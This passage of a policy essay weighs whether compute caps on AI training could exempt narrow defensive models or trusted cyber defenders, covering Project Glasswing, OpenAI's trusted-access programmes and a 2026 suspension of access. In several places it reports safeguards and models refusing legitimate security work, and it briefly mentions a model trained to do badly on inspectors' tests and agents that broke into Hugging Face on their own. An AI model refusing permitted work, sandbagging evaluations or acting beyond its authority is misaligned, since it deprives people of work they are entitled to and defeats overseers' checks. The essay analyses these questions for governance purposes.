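METAGENE-1, the sewage model that Liu and colleagues built, took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute in California, learned to predict DNA from organisms across the whole tree of life. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, each of which is one token:

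6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a company builds a small security model from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The company then trains it on another 10 billion tokens of code and past flaws, which adds less than a thousandth to the total compute.

The figure for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B comes from MIRI. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, since neither developer has published one.

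| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Under 10²⁴? | Under 10²⁵? | Under 10²⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAGENE-1 | 1.6 × 10²² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small security model | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | No public estimate | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Unknown |

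Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, defenders could still train METAGENE-1, the small security model, and antiGen, the tiny program that forecasts mutations, from scratch. But training METAGENE-1, which analyzes sewage, takes just over 10²² FLOP, so MIRI's treaty would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve it in person. The technical body could avoid this excessive requirement by promising approval to such projects in advance, which the treaty allows.

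Under the cap, Evo 2 and gpt-oss-120B would remain available only in their present form, as would the frontier models that Mozilla uses to find flaws and those that sort suspicious sewage samples for SecureBio. Losing future versions of gpt-oss-120B would be a real loss for software defenders, because it was the only model in Fort's trials that never raised a false alarm about repaired code. Defenders would still have plenty of models to choose from, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight.

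A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would let defenders train another Evo 2 or gpt-oss-120B, but not another GPT-4. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would let them train any system in the table with a compute estimate, or one with twice the compute of Grok 4. Evo 2 used about 0.2% of Aguirre's limit. An exemption for narrow systems therefore matters a lot under MIRI's cap but hardly at all under Aguirre's.

No model had reached Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote, but Grok 4 used half that much in 2025, so some of the closed models of 2026 may exceed it. Because the cap applies to a model's output as well as its training, defenders would lose those models unless lawmakers added an exception for existing models.

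### Defining "narrow"

In its appendix on liability, Keep the Future Human calls a system narrow if it has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" that its developers specifically designed and trained it for. It calls a system strongly general if it has a wide scope, does things its developers never deliberately trained it to do, and can readily learn new tasks. Aguirre gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is not general.

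These definitions work well for antiGen, which can only forecast mutations, but badly for a bug-finder like Mythos Preview. Anthropic credits that model's skill at finding flaws to general improvements, so by Aguirre's definition the ability that makes it useful to defenders is a sign of its generality.

A developer could train a model only for security work, but it would still have to read programs in many languages, work out what their authors meant, and write and run tests. A system that can do all this can do most of a programmer's job. The developer could add a filter that refuses requests unrelated to security. That would limit what customers can do with the model, but anyone who stole its parameters could remove the filter.

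Some biological models are also hard to classify. Evo 2's developers trained it only to predict the next letter of DNA, yet it can estimate whether a mutation is harmful. On a strict reading, that counts towards generality, although Evo 2 is clearly not a general assistant. A sensible regulator would consider how varied a model's tasks are, but this is a matter of judgement, and a developer with a billion dollars at stake would contest the regulator's decision.

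The European Commission already makes this kind of judgement when it decides which models its rules on general-purpose AI cover. If it wrongly leaves a model out, a company escapes some testing and paperwork, but the same mistake under a cap could let somebody train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

### Small models with large teachers

Suppose the company trains its small security model on examples written by Llama 3.1 405B. Under Keep the Future Human's accounting, the compute used to train Llama counts too, which raises the total from 7.2 × 10²³ to about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The security model is no bigger than before and may be only slightly better, but it would now exceed caps of both 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

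The accounting covers every computation that could have changed the result. Since AI models now write much of the text on the internet, a literal reading would count their training toward the total for any new model that learns from the web. Two teacher models the size of Grok 4 would use up Aguirre's whole limit. He stops the count "where a human has provided a significant change to the input", which is reasonable but invites evasion. A company could pay people to edit the teacher model's examples and argue about how much editing is significant.

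The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues counts only the computation that adjusts a new model's own parameters, so if the model is distilled from a teacher model, the teacher's computation is not counted. However, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only approved techniques, and the treaty's technical body could choose not to approve distillation.

The looser rule seems better for defenders and not very risky. Under a cap, the teacher models would stop improving, so their student models would mostly provide existing abilities at lower cost. Criminals can train students from open-weight teachers whichever rule applies. The stricter rule would also be very hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to know where every piece of training text came from.

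### More running time, and other limits of compute

gpt-oss-120B took a quarter of GPT-4's compute and is a much better programmer, because OpenAI trained it more than two years later with better methods and data. Supporters of caps know that compute is a crude measure. Keep the Future Human calls it "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* objects to both steps, though Cohere develops AI models and would have to live with the thresholds.

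MIRI replies that a developer can calculate compute before training, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards, when it may be too late. MIRI also expects compute to track ability better under its treaty, because the research ban would stop most improvements in method. These are fair reasons to base the cap on compute, but they don't help decide which systems deserve an exemption.

Running time complicates things further, because a weaker model can sometimes make up for its training by working longer. Suppose a model with 3.6 billion active parameters reads and reasons through 100,000 tokens for each of the 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel. At two operations per parameter for each token, the search takes

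2 × (3.6 × 10⁹) × 35,000 × 100,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A defender could repeat that search 40,000 times with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI would allow for training, but repeating it won't help with a flaw the model can't recognise.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether a threshold should count this computation. Aguirre counts it, while Scher and colleagues leave it out of their thresholds. Counting it would not affect defenders or criminals under Aguirre's proposal, because 2.5 × 10¹⁹ is far below his limit of 10²⁷ and his separate limit on speed would apply only to enormous data centres.

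The treaty's research ban could still matter here. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, which suggests that defenders could keep building better software around old models. But according to the commentary on the ban, it would also have to cover better algorithms for running models. A security company would want to know whether the ban covers such software, since better tools are the main way it could improve under the cap.

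### Biological models that are narrow and dangerous

Narrow systems can be dangerous too, like the tools used to disguise hazardous proteins from DNA screening software. Because of this risk, Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". A US executive order of October 2023 set a stricter rule for biological models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first compute threshold in actual use. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been at about 22 times the lower threshold and METAGENE-1 well under it. President Trump later revoked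 the order.

So some of the systems easiest to exempt from a cap as narrow are ones a government might most want to restrict. The exemption can still make sense, because MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and a model trained only on DNA won't become superintelligent. But governments would need a second rule for dangerous biology, based on a model's training data and what it can design. That rule could hinder vaccine researchers more than the cap would.

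### Exemption by purpose

Lawmakers could avoid defining "narrow" by exempting projects with a defensive purpose, as MIRI's treaty does for medical technology. Inspectors would then have to check that the purpose is genuine. The treaty gives them a good way to do this for biology, because a developer must show them all the training code and data and, on request, copies of the model during training. If the data contains only DNA, the model can't learn to write computer programs.

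The same check fails for software, because a bug-finder is trained on ordinary code and text, just as a general model is. An inspector who read every file would still not know whether the project was building a security tool or a rival to Grok 4. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of verification.

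Inspectors could test the copies instead and stop the run if the model became good at anything outside security. They would have to allow programming, though, and a model that programs well enough could help build other AI systems, which is one of the abilities MIRI fears most. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the inspectors' tests.

Politics could also block the exemption. The United States and China each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, and each would have good reason to stop the other from training a stronger bug-finder, because the other's spies could use it. Article IV of another version of the treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of the governing council for an exception, so no single country could block one if the council had three or more members. Under either procedure, an exemption would be much easier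 to get for a self-driving car or a cancer scanner.

For software, the allowance for existing models may help more than any exemption. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion further tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the level at which MIRI's treaty requires a report. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so the same chips could finish this training in about eight hours. Nobody would have to decide whether the resulting model was narrow. The drawback is that the starting model would become more outdated every year.

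### Licensed projects

Governments could instead license a few projects to train a large defensive model under supervision. Hardware could help with verification. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that stop after a set amount of training unless an authority renews permission, and training that produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used, so that an inspector wouldn't have to trust the developer's records. Scher and colleagues think hardware that can resist a determined government may take two to five years to develop, so early projects would need people on site.

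Even if the training were verified, somebody would still have to make sure that the owners of a licensed bug-finder used it only for defence, because it would be a general model. The exemption would therefore depend less on the system than on who may use it. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous.

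The proposed treaty would also let the technical body ask for a copy of the finished model. An American or Chinese company might hesitate to hand over its best model for finding bugs to a body that answers to both Washington and Beijing.

A licence is even harder to justify if the cap is meant to prevent loss of control. If nobody knows how to control a model above some size, government approval doesn't make it controllable. Consistent with this, Aguirre offers licences below 10²⁷ FLOP but none above it until the countries involved agree to lift the cap. Opponents who want a licensed project for defenders would have to show that a model just above the cap is safe in supervised hands, which would also be a good argument for a higher cap.

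### Thresholds that change

The numbers in all three proposals are starting points or examples. In MIRI's treaty, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. Aguirre would let an international agency raise or lower the limit. An earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

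Regular reviews of the cap could give defenders stronger tools without requiring anyone to settle which systems are narrow. If tests showed that models slightly above the cap were safe, the reviewers could raise it. They would need reliable evidence, and under MIRI's treaty the technical body would test new models in secure conditions to provide this evidence.

But reviews are at least as likely to lower the cap. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a cap that is meant to hold ability constant must fall just as fast. After four years, MIRI's cap would be

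10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is less compute than METAGENE-1 took. Narrow systems would need less compute too if the same improvements helped them, but progress in language models may not carry over to models of sewage. Under a low cap, the exemption for biology would therefore become more necessary each year. MIRI's research ban is supposed to slow the decline in compute requirements, though MIRI thinks the recent pace has been well above a factor of three.

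A falling cap is also harder to enforce. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post about a study of ways to verify AI treaties, suggests that every such policy may have a "breakdown point" at which training runs become too small to police. The study, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break the rules. Someone cheating with 16 H100s outside any monitored site would need two years to reach MIRI's original cap, but only nine days to reach a cap of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

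## Whether trusted defenders could be exempted

If regulators can't tell a defensive model from an offensive one, they could look at who is using it instead. A bank testing its own network and a gang planning to rob the bank may ask a model for the same thing, but the bank has a business registration and a security team that someone can contact. Anthropic and OpenAI already sort their users this way.

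Under a cap on training, exempting trusted defenders would require permission to train a model above the cap before anyone could restrict its use to those defenders. The companies' programmes have tested only the restriction on use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation on average.

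On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 members from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they included power, water and healthcare organisations, which were scarce in the first group, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too.

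In the same post Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing's two hundred organisations were at most about one in a thousand of them. Glasswing also protects organisations outside it, because a hospital gets Microsoft's patches whether or not it is a member. But Microsoft can't correct the hospital's own settings or repair its scanners.

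Anthropic decided which organisations got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for it, and that selective access also lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous for general release. Ee and Kraprayoon complain that the first group was mostly big American firms. They add that restricting a model makes it hard for outsiders to check its developer's claims about it.

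Anthropic has since widened access considerably. In August it began offering Mythos 5's security abilities through other security companies, along with $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it reorganised its separate scheme for verified security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. The table is based on the scheme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

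| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Teams that attack systems with the owner's permission | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Open to individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
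| Who reviews applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

In April, access to Mythos was limited to about 50 organisations. Now a volunteer maintainer with a passport and a paid account can apply for a version of it and may get an answer in two days.

The higher tiers still favour established firms. A small penetration-testing company without a recognised accreditation or a published finding needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. It must also run background checks and control its staff's devices. A water company that uses outside testers depends on their firm being admitted, and the firm needs a second approval before it can use the model for clients.

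Some applicants can't do anything to qualify. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the laws where an organisation operates, including the risk that somebody could force it to share its access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. A hospital software company in an authoritarian country might therefore fail because of its government, however good its security was.

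### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, followed a different principle. A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identity and other signs of trustworthiness, and to automate more of this over time. The most trusted users could also ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests.

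The first organisations OpenAI named were much like Anthropic's partners. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 17 organisations. Five of the 17 were also launch partners in Anthropic's Glasswing, and seven are banks. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams that repair open-source software and infrastructure, and Trail of Bits and Semgrep were among the first recipients.

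OpenAI later committed far more, $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, to a wider programme called Daybreak. Local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register interest. The early lists mostly left out these kinds of defenders, though a subsidy won't give a small town the staff to use the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it also has a commercial reason to sign them up.

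With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's original approach. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" on its cybersecurity scale. OpenAI planned to release the model generally but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but Fortune reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said more defenders would get access later through a tier of Daybreak.

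So a company that had objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves did so for its strongest model, at least at first. This makes it seem less likely that a cap could come with a broad exemption for defenders. The exemption would cover models stronger than any now available, and developers have been most selective about who can use their strongest models.

### Safeguards that refuse legitimate work

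Defenders outside these programmes can use many models from the same developers, but with stricter safeguards. The developers' documents show that these safeguards sometimes block legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares the company's three levels of access. The task was to write a proof of concept for a flaw that was already public, which a defender might need to confirm that a repair worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether the software was out of date. The same model wrote the proof of concept for a verified defender. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live machine.

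OpenAI says it designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, rather than to be much more capable. The defenders who needed it were therefore limited by GPT-5.5's safeguards, not by its ability.

Anthropic's public model Fable 5 and its restricted model Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately made this classifier block many more harmless requests than in any earlier release. The classifier also blocked ambiguous requests, such as asking the model to find vulnerabilities, because these could come from attackers or defenders. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable 5 would pass some legitimate security work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says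 that even approved members of its verification programme may meet refusals for work that their tier allows.

None of these documents gives figures for how often defenders meet refusals, so the size of the problem is unclear. It probably affects penetration testers and malware analysts much more than maintainers. By October, Anthropic's list of tasks that anyone could do with its generally available models included patching known flaws and searching one's own code for new ones.

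Saxe's complaint about guardrails therefore has some basis, but a cap on training wouldn't cause any refusals and might make some unnecessary. Developers make their models refuse this work to keep a capability from attackers, which achieves little once attackers can download an equally good open-weight model. If training were capped at today's frontier, open-weight developers would eventually catch up, and the safeguards on the older models would matter less.

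### The suspension of June 2026

The closest thing to a test of what happens when defenders lose a model began on 12 June 2026. That day, Anthropic received a US directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners three days earlier. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

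Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government made an exception for trusted defenders by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, citing the news site Semafor, puts the number at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners".

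Foreign defenders still had no access on 30 June, when the government lifted all the controls while Anthropic was negotiating for its international partners and some American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned the next day and that Lutnick confirmed the change. The favoured American organisations had been without Mythos 5 for about 14 days, and the public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

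The best-documented loss of access was at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relies on two anonymous sources. One said the agency had told some analysts they would lose Mythos. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

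The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA's red teams had also lost access to Mythos, because their permission to use it came through Glasswing. A red team is authorised to break into its own side's networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. So an order aimed at foreigners apparently interrupted the defence of US government systems. Defense One's sources didn't say how many tests the teams had to cancel, or whether they carried on with another tool.

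Other defenders had several alternatives. Anthropic's other models remained available, including Opus 4.8, which powered Claude Security, the company's product for scanning code and suggesting patches. OpenAI's programme continued as before. If Mythos Preview also remained available, as Anthropic's statement implies, most Glasswing partners went back to the model they had been using until three days earlier.

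Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that had led to the order. If so, defenders could do that work without Fable 5, but the comparison covers only a few simple flaws. In the same post, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so defenders may have had no substitute for it in the hardest work.

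Anthropic had an interest in both statements. It wanted the government to lift the order, which was easier if Fable 5 had given nobody unusual capabilities, and it sells Mythos 5 as a model that no other matches. Both statements can be true, because the safeguards on Fable 5 blocked much of what the underlying model could do. Bloomberg, Fortune and Engadget support the main dates and the government's role, but the comparison between models comes from Anthropic.

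### What the suspension can show about a cap

Two weeks is too short to produce much visible harm. In the simple model of a head start, suppose that defenders were repairing flaws at a rate of 0.1 a month and all their work stopped for half a month. The share of the open flaws that they would otherwise have repaired in that time is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5%

At a rate of 0.03 a month, roughly that of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported, the estimated loss is about 1.5%. The real loss must have been smaller, because defenders still had other models and maintainers already had a long backlog of flaws to fix. Nobody could detect an effect that small in break-in figures, so the lack of a disaster in June is very weak evidence about whether defenders need strong models.

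The suspension also differed greatly from a cap on new training, because it withdrew models that people were using and only one country imposed it. A cap would harm defenders little at first and more each year. To learn how a cap would affect a browser maker, someone would need to follow the company for a year or two without new models and compare it with the attackers it faced over the same period.

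The episode is better evidence about exemptions. The government wrote one in 14 days, covering organisations that run infrastructure, which is roughly what supporters of trusted access want. But the exemption came after the withdrawal and left out defenders abroad whose software Americans may depend on. If a cap ever required governments to withdraw existing models, they would do better to list the exempt defenders before the order took effect.

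To satisfy the government, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, which the company admits flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked questions in basic biology. Trusted defenders got Mythos 5 back with fewer safeguards, while everyone else got a public model that was less useful for security than before.

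### Who would choose the trusted users

A list of trusted users becomes harder to keep secure as it grows. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance in a given year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With 200 trusted users, the chance of a leak is 87%, and with the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic has in mind, leaks are certain. There was already a small leak in April, when unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). A leaked account is much less serious than the theft of a model's parameters because the developer can close it, but somebody has to notice the leak first. Both companies therefore want to see what trusted users do with their models, and Anthropic generally requires members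 to let it retain their data.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from acting on its own, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Exempting trusted defenders therefore makes sense only if the main danger is misuse.

Even then, countries would have to agree on who the users should be. So far, American companies and the American government have decided. Anthropic picked Glasswing's first members, the Commerce Department approved the list in June, and since October the two have jointly reviewed applicants for the highest tier. China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty, and after June European governments might not either. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries which see Washington restrict access to the best models have a strong incentive to build their own or find a less restrictive supplier. A country that built its own would be violating a worldwide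 cap.

Parts of the same government can disagree about whom to trust, and two rival governments would find agreement far harder. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and trying to cut the company off.

Each country could nominate its own defenders, but the agencies most skilled at defence often also spy. China would probably not approve a list that included the NSA, and the United States would object to the NSA's Chinese counterpart. A list of hospitals, water companies and software maintainers would be easier to accept. A government might still order one of them to hand over its access, a risk Anthropic already weighs when it decides whom to admit.

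A treaty could avoid much of this by exempting a service instead of a list of users. An international body would run the strong model itself and send only reports and tested patches to maintainers in every member country. Anthropic allows a similar commercial arrangement, in which a security firm's staff operate the model and the customer receives only the finished work. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind in the medium term.

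Such a body wouldn't have to vet hundreds of thousands of applicants, and no company or spy agency would need direct access to the model. But it would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in the world's software, which every intelligence agency would want to steal. Few banks would show it their private code. It would suit open-source software best, since anyone can already read the code. The volunteers who maintain that software have more reports than they can handle, though, so the body would need to pay engineers to help with repairs.
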